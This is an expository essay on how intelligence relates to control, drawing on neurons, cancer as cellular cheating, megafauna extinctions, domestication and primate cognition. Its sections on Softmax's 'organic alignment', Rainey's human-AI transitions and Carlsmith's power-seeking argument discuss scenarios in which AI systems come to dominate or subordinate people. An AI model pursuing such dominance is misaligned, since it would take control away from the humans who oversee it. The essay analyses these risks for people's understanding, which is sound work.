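The simplest model of this, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It can't do some very easy tasks, such as firing only when exactly one of two inputs is active. If the inputs have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, each weight must exceed $\theta$, but $w_1 + w_2$ must not. The threshold can't be negative, because the unit has to stay silent when neither input is active. But then $w_1 + w_2$ is more than $2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$, so no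 choice of weights works.

Three such units can do the task together. The first fires if either input is active, the second fires only if both are, and the third, the output unit, fires when the first excites it and the second doesn't inhibit it. No unit can do the task alone, and the same three units compute something else when connected differently, so the ability is a property of their arrangement.

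Real neurons are more capable than perceptrons. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes experiments in which dendrites could solve this same two-input problem. The dendrites' electrical pulses were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when the input was stronger.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They fed random input to a detailed computer simulation of a rat cortical neuron and trained networks to predict its output to the millisecond. A textbook model neuron needed a network with one hidden unit. The detailed simulation needed seven layers of 128 channels each, which their research centre estimated as around 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Much of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor,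 whose current depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When they removed that receptor from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units was enough.

Beniaguev and colleagues stress that this figure is an upper limit, because a smaller network might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), by another group, describes a model built to resemble a neuron that matched the same kind of simulation with a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions. Being hard to imitate also doesn't make a neuron intelligent, since turbulent water is hard to predict too.

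Human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons by this test, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, so the parts differ somewhat between species. But the connections also matter a great deal. *Of mice and men* reconstructed parts of the human and mouse cortex on a computer and found that the human networks were more complex. The number and size of the neurons could not explain the difference. The shape of the dendrites, which affects which cells connect, explained it better. In an experiment reported in 2000, Laurie von Melchner and colleagues redirected ferrets' nerves from the eye into the brain's hearing pathway at birth. The animals responded to light through that pathway as something they saw.

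### How cells came to share one fate

The distant ancestors of animal cells lived alone and divided independently. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) count at least seven separate origins of complex multicellular life, among animals, plants, fungi and algae, in *Cancer across the tree of life*. The first step toward multicellular life may be easy. Will Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) let yeast settle in a tube each day and kept only the cells that sank fastest. Within 60 days the yeast had evolved to grow in clusters of cells that stayed attached after dividing.

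Staying together doesn't explain why most cells in a body give up leaving descendants of their own. The usual explanation starts from common genes. A gene for helping tends to spread when

$$r b > c$$

where $c$ is what the helper loses in reproduction, $b$ is what the recipient gains, and $r$ measures how closely related they are. For full siblings $r$ is one half. For the cells of one body, which all descend from a single fertilised egg, it is almost exactly 1. A skin cell leaves no line of its own, but the eggs or sperm carry nearly all of its genes onwards.

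In most animals, only a small set of cells, the germ line, can contribute to the next generation, and each new body begins as one cell. This keeps selfish mutations from spreading across generations. A mutation that makes a liver cell divide at the expense of other cells dies with the body. If the mutation arises in the germ line instead, the offspring carries it in every cell and probably never develops.

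The slime mould *Dictyostelium* shows what can happen without that bottleneck. Its cells live alone until they starve, then gather into a stalked body. About a fifth die to form the stalk, which lifts the rest as spores. Because the cells gather from their surroundings, unrelated strains can end up in one body. Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) kept the strains thoroughly mixed for about thirty rounds of this cycle. Cheats, which made more than their share of spores, spread, and some could no longer form a working body by themselves.

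Division of labour then makes it difficult for a cell to leave. A heart muscle cell depends on other cells for food, oxygen and the removal of waste, so it could not survive in a pond. Animals also suppress cheating cells directly, through several overlapping checks on division. A cell with damaged DNA often stops dividing or destroys itself. Aktipis and colleagues note that large, long-lived animals have less cancer than their number of cells would predict. In elephants, this may be partly because they have about twenty copies of a gene that triggers such self-destruction, while people have one.

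Cells also die when nothing is wrong with them. The roundworm *C. elegans* produces 1,090 body cells as it develops into an adult hermaphrodite, and 131 of them die on schedule. In vertebrate embryos, roughly half of the neurons that grow out towards muscles die. Ron Sender and Ron Milo estimated in 2021 that an adult human replaces about 330 billion cells a day, mostly in the blood and the lining of the gut. Being part of the body protects a cell only while the body needs it for development or upkeep.

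### Cancer and evolution inside a tumour

Cancer begins when a cell lineage escapes these controls. Aktipis and colleagues describe it as cheating on five kinds of cooperation: cancer cells divide when they should not, fail to die, stop doing their specialised work, take more than their share of resources and damage the tissue around them. About one person in five develops cancer in their lifetime, a high failure rate for a system of nearly identical cells that natural selection has refined for hundreds of millions of years.

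Tumours evolve resistance to drugs in the same way as bacteria do. A tumour the size of a grape can contain a billion cells, so a few will often resist a drug before the patient takes it. Luis Diaz and colleagues (2012) tracked resistance in people with bowel cancer taking a drug that blocks a growth signal at the cell's surface. Of 24 patients whose tumours initially had no detectable mutations in the KRAS gene, nine developed detectable ones, usually after five or six months. These mutations keep the growth signal switched on further inside the cell, where the drug has no effect. The researchers' calculations suggested that the resistant cells were present before treatment began.

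Combining drugs helps against cancer as it does against tuberculosis, and combinations now cure most childhood leukaemia. Another approach is to contain a tumour instead of destroying it. Jingsong Zhang and colleagues (2022) paused a prostate cancer drug whenever a blood marker had halved, so that cells sensitive to the drug would survive and compete with the resistant ones. This held the disease back for more than twice as long as continuous treatment, though the trial was small and didn't assign patients at random.

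Bacteria can carry resistance to new hosts, but almost every tumour dies with its host, and the next one has to evolve resistance afresh. The exceptions are a few cancers that spread between animals, including one that has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years.

### Levin's account of cells and their goals

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, explains cooperation between cells by what they can sense and try to bring about. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019), he argues that single cells pursue small goals, such as keeping their own chemistry in balance, while groups of cells pursue larger ones, such as building a limb of the right length. In one of his examples, experimenters put tadpoles' eyes and jaws in the wrong places. The organs move along unusual paths and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog face, although no single cell has a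 record of what a face should look like.

Levin ranks agents by their "cognitive light cone", the most distant events in space and time that they can measure and try to affect. A tick's is tiny, a dog's covers its surroundings but doesn't extend to next month, and a person's can extend across the planet and decades ahead. Cells enlarge theirs by joining up through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* explains that such a molecule carries no label showing which cell it came from, so connected cells can hardly keep their information separate. If a cell loses these connections, its goals shrink to its own survival and growth, which on this account is what happens in cancer. Levin thinks cells in a healthy body are just as selfish as cancer cells, but the self they serve is larger.

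Levin cites experiments on tadpoles to support this. Changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells spread like a cancer in genetically normal animals, and an opposite change stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours.

Critics object that this stretches the word "goal". Levin applies it, as engineers do, to any feedback system that works to maximise some state of affairs, and a thermostat comes close to that. In ordinary use, having a goal involves wanting something, or at least being able to represent it. If "the tissue has the goal of making a face" means only that feedback corrects errors until a face forms, the word adds nothing. Levin replies that scientists should judge a metaphor by whether it improves prediction and control.

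This is a fair standard, but the tadpole results don't settle whether the word "goal" applies to cells. They show that electrical signals between cells help to prevent cancer, at least in tadpoles, and a biologist could describe the cancer as a broken feedback loop without using the word "goal". Using the word loosely does little harm in a study of limb growth, but it becomes a problem when someone reasons from cells to people, who have goals in the full sense and can object to how a larger system treats them.

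### Whether people could be parts of a larger intelligence

Softmax, a San Francisco company co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear, wants people and AI systems to cooperate as cells in a body do, which it calls "organic alignment". Its mission statement, *scaling alignment*, says that cells specialise in different roles but share the goal of the organism's flourishing, until the "we" of the cells becomes an "I". Softmax expects the alternative, making AI follow a person or a set of rules, to fail as AI becomes more capable. It plans to train simple agents to cooperate in small groups inside game-like simulations, then build up to larger groups and eventually include people. Shear concedes that organic alignment could also fail, and *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* quotes him as saying that its failures would look like cancer.

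Softmax's account leaves out reproduction, which is much of the reason that cells in a body cooperate. People and AI systems have no genes in common, so the closer biological comparison is with partnerships between unrelated organisms. The mitochondria that supply energy to human cells descend from free-living bacteria, and they now pass from mother to child inside the egg. In such cases the partners' interests align because neither can reproduce without the other.

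Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment that imposed a shared fate on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green. The strains grew together in 60 small wells. Every two days the experimenters discarded half of the mixtures and used each remaining mixture to start two new ones. The faster-growing green strain took over when they chose the survivors at random, but both strains were still there after 35 rounds when they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance.

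How a partner spreads also affects how much harm it does. In 1991 James Bull and colleagues grew bacteria with a virus that can live inside them without killing them. Strains that did little harm outcompeted the others when the virus could pass only from a cell to its daughters, but more harmful strains did better when it could also infect new cells.

Today's AI systems spread much more like an infection than an inheritance. A company can copy one model to millions of users, and the model's success doesn't depend on whether any particular user has children who thrive. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, has proposed a counterpart to shared reproduction. If a law required every child to receive a copy of the parents' AI, including what it had learned from them, families would pass down their AI along with their genes, and natural selection could act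 on the two together. Rainey expects people and AI to become dependent on each other rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with a human generation time of about 25 years. Companies replace their models within months, so the traits that attract developers and buyers would have dozens of rounds of replacement in which to spread before natural selection had acted on one generation of families.

Companies might reproduce faster than families. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that a business could store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, copy that system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that copied themselves most reliably. But the staff would not reproduce along with the business. The business would keep those who complied with the system and replace the others, much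 as a body replaces the lining of its gut.

Softmax could reply that shared reproduction is unnecessary. Orchestras, companies and countries hold together without it, and an AI system's goals come from its training, so a developer might be able to instil shared goals directly. That may be true, but then the body is no evidence that the plan will work. Cells cooperate because they have a common ancestor, share a single route to the next generation and are constantly policed, not because anyone taught them to. Even with all of this in place, cancer is common.

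The result also might not be a larger intelligence. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that people and AI could evolve as a unit without thinking as one.

If people and AI did merge, people might not like their position. The ancestors of mitochondria lost most of their genes, and the cell nucleus, which descends largely from the other partner in that merger, now regulates mitochondria. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that people could end up in the same subordinate role, and that having created the AI would not protect them.

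## Large mammals

People have far more control over large mammals than over insects or bacteria, even though large mammals are much closer to people in intelligence. Governments decide how many wolves hunters may shoot, farmers decide which bulls will breed, and the world's mountain gorillas live in two forests that people could clear within a few years. Rhinoceroses would also be easier to get rid of than mosquitoes, so a wider gap in intelligence does not always mean more control.

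### The prehistoric extinctions

Until about 50,000 years ago, animals as big as rhinoceroses and elephants lived on every continent except Antarctica. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed a tonne or more survived. Small mammals, plants and sea creatures lost few species in the same period.

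| Region | Main period of losses | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | In Australia, every land species over 50 kg |
| Northern Eurasia | In stages, 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | Mammoths, woolly rhinoceroses, giant deer |
| North and South America | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | All elephant relatives, ground sloths and native horses |
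| Africa and southern Asia | Spread over a much longer time | Fewer species, including some elephants and a giant buffalo |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Giant lemurs, elephant birds |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | Moas |

The timing of the extinctions roughly follows the spread of modern humans, who reached Australia long before the Americas and reached Madagascar and New Zealand much later. The losses were mildest in Africa and southern Asia, where humans and their ancestors had hunted longest. Animals there may have adapted gradually to human hunters, or the most vulnerable species may have died out much earlier.

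The main rival explanation is climate, since many American species went extinct as the last ice age was ending. Svenning and colleagues object that ice sheets had advanced and retreated many times over the previous million years without a similar wave of extinctions. Elephant relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years, surviving all of those changes, before they went extinct.

Worldwide comparisons also suggest that people caused the extinctions. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses country by country and found that their severity depended strongly on the history of human settlement. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) examined 139 surviving species of large mammals, using genetic variation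 within living animals' genomes to estimate roughly how many ancestors they had at different times. More than 90 percent of the species had declined steeply, and the declines fitted human expansion better than climate.

The cause of the decline in large mammals is harder to determine in North America. Researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated bones from each period as a stand-in for the number of animals, and dated hearths and other remains as a stand-in for the number of people. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, concluded that hunting explained three of the cases they examined and that five others were consistent with climate change. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reanalysed the same data with a method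 that allows for the uncertainty in each date. They found that large animals declined when temperatures fell, but found no relationship with human numbers.

Pelton and colleagues argued that nobody has accurately measured either population for those years, in a critique to which Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) replied. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (Surovell, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the human data. It simulates a small founding group of people that grows and hunts an animal to extinction over about five centuries. With 30 dated samples each of bones and campsites, the youngest bone typically missed the true extinction by 58 years, while the oldest campsite missed the true arrival by 486. In more than half of the runs, the animals seemed to have died out before people arrived. The simulation assumes that hunters caused the extinction,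 so it can't show that they did, but it makes a lack of evidence for human presence much weaker evidence against them.

The evidence that hunting caused the extinctions is weakest in Australia. Archaeologists have found no kill sites there, and *Australia's First Peoples* argues that a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo, once interpreted as butchery, was made after the bone had dried out or fossilised. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* finds that the extinctions did not track the climate, but also estimates that the animals lasted about 13,500 years after people arrived. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* favours a combination of human and climatic causes. So few fossils are securely dated that, according to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular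 phylogeny*, a handful of new ones could shift the evidence either way.

I think people were the main cause of the extinctions, given the worldwide pattern, even though the evidence from some continents is weak. But this was a strange kind of control, because the hunters could wipe out mammoths, yet it is very unlikely that any of them decided to or even knew it was happening.

### Why a small extra kill is enough

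An elephant is pregnant for about 22 months and usually has one calf every four or five years. Breeding this slowly works well for a species whose adults rarely die young, and many of the largest plant-eaters probably had no predators as adults until people began hunting them with spears, traps and fire.

Let $N_t$ be the number of animals in year $t$, $\lambda$ (lambda) the factor by which the population can grow in a year when food is plentiful, and $k$ the share that hunters kill. Then

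$$N_{t+1} = \lambda (1 - k) N_t$$

Suppose that a herd of 10,000 mammoths can grow by at most 3 percent a year, and that each year hunters kill 4 percent of the herd after that growth. In the first year the herd grows to 10,300, the hunters kill 412 and 9,888 remain, a loss of about 1 percent that nobody would notice. About 3,200 mammoths are left after a century, 1,050 after two centuries and 36 after five. Someone who hunted for forty years would see the herd shrink by a little over a third and might blame bad weather.

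The population declines whenever $k$ is greater than $1 - 1/\lambda$. For these mammoths the limit is 2.9 percent, or about one animal in 34. A rabbit population that can triple in a year has a limit of 67 percent, so hunters would have to kill two in every three rabbits each year to stop it from growing.

Only extra deaths count towards $k$, so killing an old animal that would have died that winter anyway does not add to it. *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth* uses similar limits from simulations by the archaeologist Steven Mithen. In these simulations, hunting that killed more than an extra 2.7 percent of a healthy mammoth population each year could wipe it out, and 0.35 percent could be enough for a weak one. This suggests how climate and hunting might have combined to kill off the mammoths, since a herd short of food can survive far less hunting.

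The formula assumes that hunters kill fewer animals as the herd shrinks. In Surovell's simulation they don't, because they can live on other food and keep killing whatever large animals they meet. The simulation starts with 100 people and 100,000 animals the size of an extinct American camel. Each person kills 0.75 animals a year, so the hunters kill 75 in the first year. The herd can grow by at most 14 percent a year. It can replace the most losses, 3,500 a year, when it is at half its full size and food is easier to find. Once there are about 4,700 people, their kills exceed that limit. The human population, growing by at most 1 percent a year, reaches that size after roughly 450 years, and the last animal dies in year 514.

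Breeding rate doesn't fully explain which species died out, or in what order. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* reports that in Australia and New Guinea the species that should have been most sensitive to extra deaths did not disappear first. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* supports a large role for hunters, but notes that the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, survived even though it was probably their favourite prey.

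Intelligence may have slightly improved a species' chances of survival. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared the skulls of 50 extinct and 291 living species. Living species had brains 53 percent larger on average, after adjustment for body size and for differences between the main groups of mammals. The difference fell to 14 percent after full adjustment for how closely the species were related. Body size was still the better predictor of extinction, and brain size is a rough guide to intelligence. The finding nevertheless counts slightly against the idea that danger is greatest when the gap is small, because species closer to people in brain size were more likely to survive. Neanderthals are an exception, since they were closer still and died out.

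### Control without extinction

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, went extinct when the last known one died in a Polish forest in 1627. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, and people control what most of them eat, whether they mate and when they die. Cattle are in no danger of extinction, because people want milk, leather and beef.

Two estimates of the total weight of the world's mammals, both from the same institute, show the extent of this change. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues (2018) measured the carbon in living things, and Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) measured body weight.

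| Share of all mammal biomass | Bar-On and colleagues | Greenspoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 36% |
| Livestock | 60% | 58% |
| Wild mammals, including whales | 4% | 6% |

In the 2023 estimate, wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, roughly as much as the world's dogs, while livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes.

Estimates of the total mass of wild mammals are uncertain. Luca Santini and colleagues used local population densities instead and got 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that this is implausibly high and that ten species account for about 85 percent of it. Even at 55 million tonnes, those animals would weigh less than a tenth as much as livestock. The comparison with prehistoric times is less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to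 misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the estimate for the past is too low, and so disputes the often repeated claim that large land mammals, counting people and livestock, now weigh more than four times as much in total as they did before the extinctions.

A species can be abundant while its members live badly. Most pigs are killed at about six months old, and many sows spend much of their lives in crates too narrow to turn round in. Farming keeps the population large, but it also gives people a reason to spend little on each animal, which is rarely good for the animal.

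### Wolves and dogs

The domestication of wolves changed both wolves and people. Dogs became distinct from wolves at least 14,000 years ago, the age of a dog buried with a man and a woman at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany. Nobody knows how the relationship began. People may have raised wolf pups and kept the tamest. Alternatively, wolves that were less afraid of people may have fed on scraps around camps and left more young, in which case domestication could have begun without anyone planning it.

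Selection for tameness can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding only the least fearful foxes from fur farms, and within a few decades most of the cubs were seeking out human company. The foxes came from Canadian stock that farmers had probably already bred for calmness, so the experiment did not start with wild animals. Dogs have changed in digestion as well as temperament. Erik Axelsson and colleagues (2013) found that dogs carry many more copies of a gene for digesting starch than wolves do, which suits an animal that eats human leftovers.

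Domestication mostly changed how people lived. Dogs made it easier to track game, guard camps, move herds and cross snow. Cattle had a clearer effect on human genes. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but mutations that preserve it into adulthood spread widely among peoples who kept dairy animals. Cattle did not cause this deliberately, just as the first scavenging wolves did not plan to become dogs.

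There are now at least 700 million dogs and perhaps 250,000 wolves. The wolves that joined people left far more descendants than those that avoided them, but those descendants live under human control. People choose the mates of pedigree dogs and have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

### Recoveries

Whaling ships killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues (2019) estimated that the humpbacks of the western South Atlantic had fallen to about 450 by the 1950s and since recovered to about 25,000. The International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, protected southern humpbacks in 1963 and agreed in 1982 to suspend all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The recovery began before this general ban, though it was slow at first because Soviet fleets kept whaling illegally. Public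 campaigns helped win the ban, as did cheap substitutes for whale oil, which had left fewer countries with a whaling industry to defend.

A hunting ban does not protect whales from other threats. The grey whales of the eastern North Pacific recovered to about 27,000 by 2016, but US government scientists estimated that only about 13,000 remained in early 2025. Changes in the Arctic probably caused the decline by reducing the whales' food.

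Europe's large carnivores have recovered in populated countryside. Svenning and colleagues cite growth of more than 1,800 percent in the continent's wolf population since the early 1960s. Cecilia Di Bernardi and colleagues (2025) estimate that there were at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, up from about 12,000 a decade earlier. The Iberian lynx population grew from fewer than 100 in 2002 to about 2,400 in 2024, helped by captive breeding and releases. An international treaty of 1979 and a European Union law of 1992 restricted the killing of these animals, and governments compensate farmers for lost livestock and help pay for fences and guard dogs. Wolves also benefited as people left the countryside and deer returned.

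That protection lasts only as long as voters and governments want it. In 2025 the European Union downgraded the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected", which makes it easier for countries to allow hunting. The wolves' behavior had not changed, but they had become common enough to bother more farmers.

Mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The latest published total is 1,063, based on counts from 2015 to 2018. Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population* reports 604 in the Virunga mountains and 459 in the Bwindi-Sarambwe forest. A new census is complete but unpublished, and a Ugandan official said its preliminary data show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's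 mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

Ordinary conservation tries to keep people from harming animals, mainly through law enforcement and projects for nearby communities. The Virunga gorillas also get what *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* calls "extreme" conservation, in which staff watch individual gorillas closely and vets treat those with life-threatening injuries or illnesses. This works only with gorillas that tolerate people nearby. According to *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif*, the population grew by 3 to 4 percent a year between 2003 and 2016, with almost all of the growth in groups used to people. At that rate, the slow-breeder formula implies that poachers could stop the recovery by killing one gorilla in 25 each year.

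Tourists pay for much of this. *Lack of Rule-Adherence During Mountain Gorilla Tourism Encounters* reports that Bwindi received about 3,000 visitors a year in the 1990s and more than 15,000 by 2011. Local communities get part of the permit money. Tourism is also one of the main dangers to the gorillas, because they can catch human diseases from visitors.

Grauer's gorilla, which belongs to the same species as the mountain gorilla, lives in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its population has fallen by about 60 percent in roughly twenty years, to fewer than 7,000. Nobody has suggested that Grauer's gorillas are less intelligent than mountain gorillas. They live among mines and armed conflict, with much less protection, although Senckenberg notes that their numbers have held steady in some forests that local communities manage. The gorilla problem rests on gorillas' dependence on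 humans, and the two subspecies show that this dependence can lead to recovery or collapse.

People stopped killing these animals because they came to value them, passed laws and found the money to enforce the laws, not because the animals made them stop. Breeding fairly quickly and travelling long distances helped wolves recover, but wolves could also do both in the nineteenth century, when people were exterminating them.

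### Rats and rabbits

Rats have survived much greater efforts to exterminate them than mammoths ever faced, although an elephant's cortex has about 180 times as many neurons as a rat's. The animals that have best resisted extermination are therefore not the most intelligent.

A brown rat is pregnant for about three weeks, often has eight or more young, and can breed at two or three months old. If survivors can double their numbers every three months, a city's rat population will recover from a campaign that kills 90 percent of it in about ten months. Rats also avoid unfamiliar food, and those that feel ill after eating a bait learn not to touch it again. Warfarin, a poison that works too slowly for rats to connect the illness with the bait, came into wide use around 1950, and by 1958 there were resistant rats in Scotland. Jonathan Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that rat numbers were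 rising in 11 of the 16 cities they studied and falling in three.

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in south-eastern Australia, and within about fifty years their descendants had reached the other side of the continent. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long to keep them out, but rabbits had crossed its route before workers finished it in 1907. Shooting, trapping and poisoning also failed to control them, and the myxoma virus worked only for a time.

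People have, however, eliminated rats and rabbits from some islands. On Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, the Australian government eliminated rabbits, rats and mice together. Helicopters spread poisoned bait across the island, and hunters with dogs then spent years searching for survivors. The government declared the island clear in 2014. Dena Spatz and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,550 attempts to remove harmful mammals and other vertebrates from islands and found that 88 percent had succeeded. People can eliminate even fast-breeding species from an island because they can reach every animal and keep new ones from arriving.

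Fast breeding doesn't guarantee success either. In its native Spain and Portugal, the European rabbit has declined so much from disease and habitat loss that conservationists class it as endangered. Some conservationists breed and release rabbits there, partly to feed the lynx.

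## Apes, Neanderthals and the rise of human power

People are more intelligent than chimpanzees and decide what happens to them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than leopards but don't control them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that chimpanzees are also much more intelligent than mice but never decided what happened to them. If intelligence alone gives a species control over others, there should be signs of such control among animals that live together without people.

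### Unequal animals without people

Leopards may have caused almost 40 percent of adult deaths in some chimpanzee populations, according to an estimate cited in *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter* (Corredor-Ospina, Kreyer and colleagues, 2021). Apes can fight back as a group, and chimpanzees sometimes chase leopards and take their prey. In July 2020 the researchers watched 11 bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, surround a young male leopard in a tree for about two hours. Three of the bonobos repeatedly went within a few metres of the leopard, which charged at them and then retreated. Neither side touched the other, and the bonobos eventually left. A group of apes can thus intimidate an animal that could kill any one of them, but this is much less than the power to decide whether leopards survive as a species.

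Chimpanzee hunting was the main reason the number of red colobus monkeys at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, fell by about 89 percent over 33 years. *Primate Population Dynamics Over 32.9 Years at Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda* (2011) describes this as apparently the first documented case of one nonhuman primate causing another's decline by predation. Intelligence doesn't explain the decline well, because chimpanzees elsewhere are presumably just as intelligent. Ngogo has the largest chimpanzee community ever recorded. *Redtail and red colobus monkeys show intersite urinary cortisol concentration variation* reports that its members hunt other monkeys much less than red colobus. Over 47 years of counts, described in *Primate Population Dynamics in Ngogo*, mangabeys became more common and baboon numbers showed no clear trend.

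Chimpanzees have also killed gorillas, which are much closer to them in intelligence. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) reports nine meetings between the two species in Gabon from 2014 to 2018. All were peaceful, and both species fed in the same tree during two of them. In 2019 chimpanzees twice attacked gorilla groups that they greatly outnumbered, killing an infant each time. They ate most of the second infant, so they may have been hunting rather than removing a rival. Eleven meetings are too few to show whether similar intelligence makes two species more dangerous to each other.

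Intelligence can be a disadvantage in some contests. A comment on the forum post gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve beats one who reasons about what to do, because the reasoning driver's best response is to swerve.

### What a person can do alone

Carlsmith notes that a single person without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent.

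One of Henrich's examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate cakes made from nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, and died even though they had plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably not learned how to prepare it safely. John King, the expedition's survivor, lived with the Yandruwandha until rescuers arrived.

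People can make such knowledge worse by reasoning for themselves. Bitter manioc, a starchy root, contains cyanide, and cooks make it edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious harm over time. A cook who left out a step would save work, notice nothing wrong and perhaps fall ill years later, so copying the method faithfully is safer than experimenting.

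Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested whether young children are better than apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. They gave 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks covered space, quantity and cause and effect, while the social tasks covered imitation, communication and understanding what others see or intend. Children and chimpanzees both solved about 68 percent of the physical tasks. Children solved about 74 percent of the social tasks, while both ape species solved between 33 and 36 percent.

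These results fit Henrich's argument, but they don't show that people and chimpanzees have equal intelligence outside social life. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had years of development ahead of them. The experimenters were human, which probably made the social tasks easier for the children. The tests may also miss important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that monkeys did about as well as apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found a similar result for a bird.

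Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested cumulative learning more directly, using a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in about 30 hours. In five of the eight groups of young children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children taught and copied one another and shared the rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly did.

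### How groups lose technology

Henrich has a mathematical model of why a group might lose skills. Suppose that in each generation $N$ people try to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount $\alpha$, but some learners get lucky or have a good idea and do better. If $\beta$ measures how much the copies vary, the expected change in the best person's skill per generation is

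$$\Delta z = \beta(\ln N + 0.577) - \alpha$$

The logarithm appears because a larger group is more likely to include an unusually good copy. Skill grows only if the number of learners, $N$, exceeds $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. A group needs about 1,700 learners to avoid losing the skill if $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$, but only about 600 if it is seven times $\beta$. A population of 1,000 would therefore lose the skill in the first case and improve it in the second, even though its members copy only slightly better in the second case.

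Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. He argued that its few thousand people were too few to maintain complex technology, and so lost it. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review that disputes this. The Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools, but they made stone tools, clothes and canoes that were more complex.

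The loss is clearer among the Inughuit of north-western Greenland. *Introducing the North Water* reports that they had no bows, fishing spears or kayaks when outsiders reached them in the early nineteenth century. By the 1850s only about 140 Inughuit were left. Around 16 migrants from Baffin Island later taught them to use all three tools again. One migrant recalled that the country had been full of reindeer and salmon that the Inughuit could not catch. This testimony comes from the teachers, who may have exaggerated. Still, a lack of intelligence is a difficult explanation to support, because the same people soon learned to use the tools. Isolation and small numbers explain the loss better, although the deaths of a few knowledgeable people could have had the same effect.

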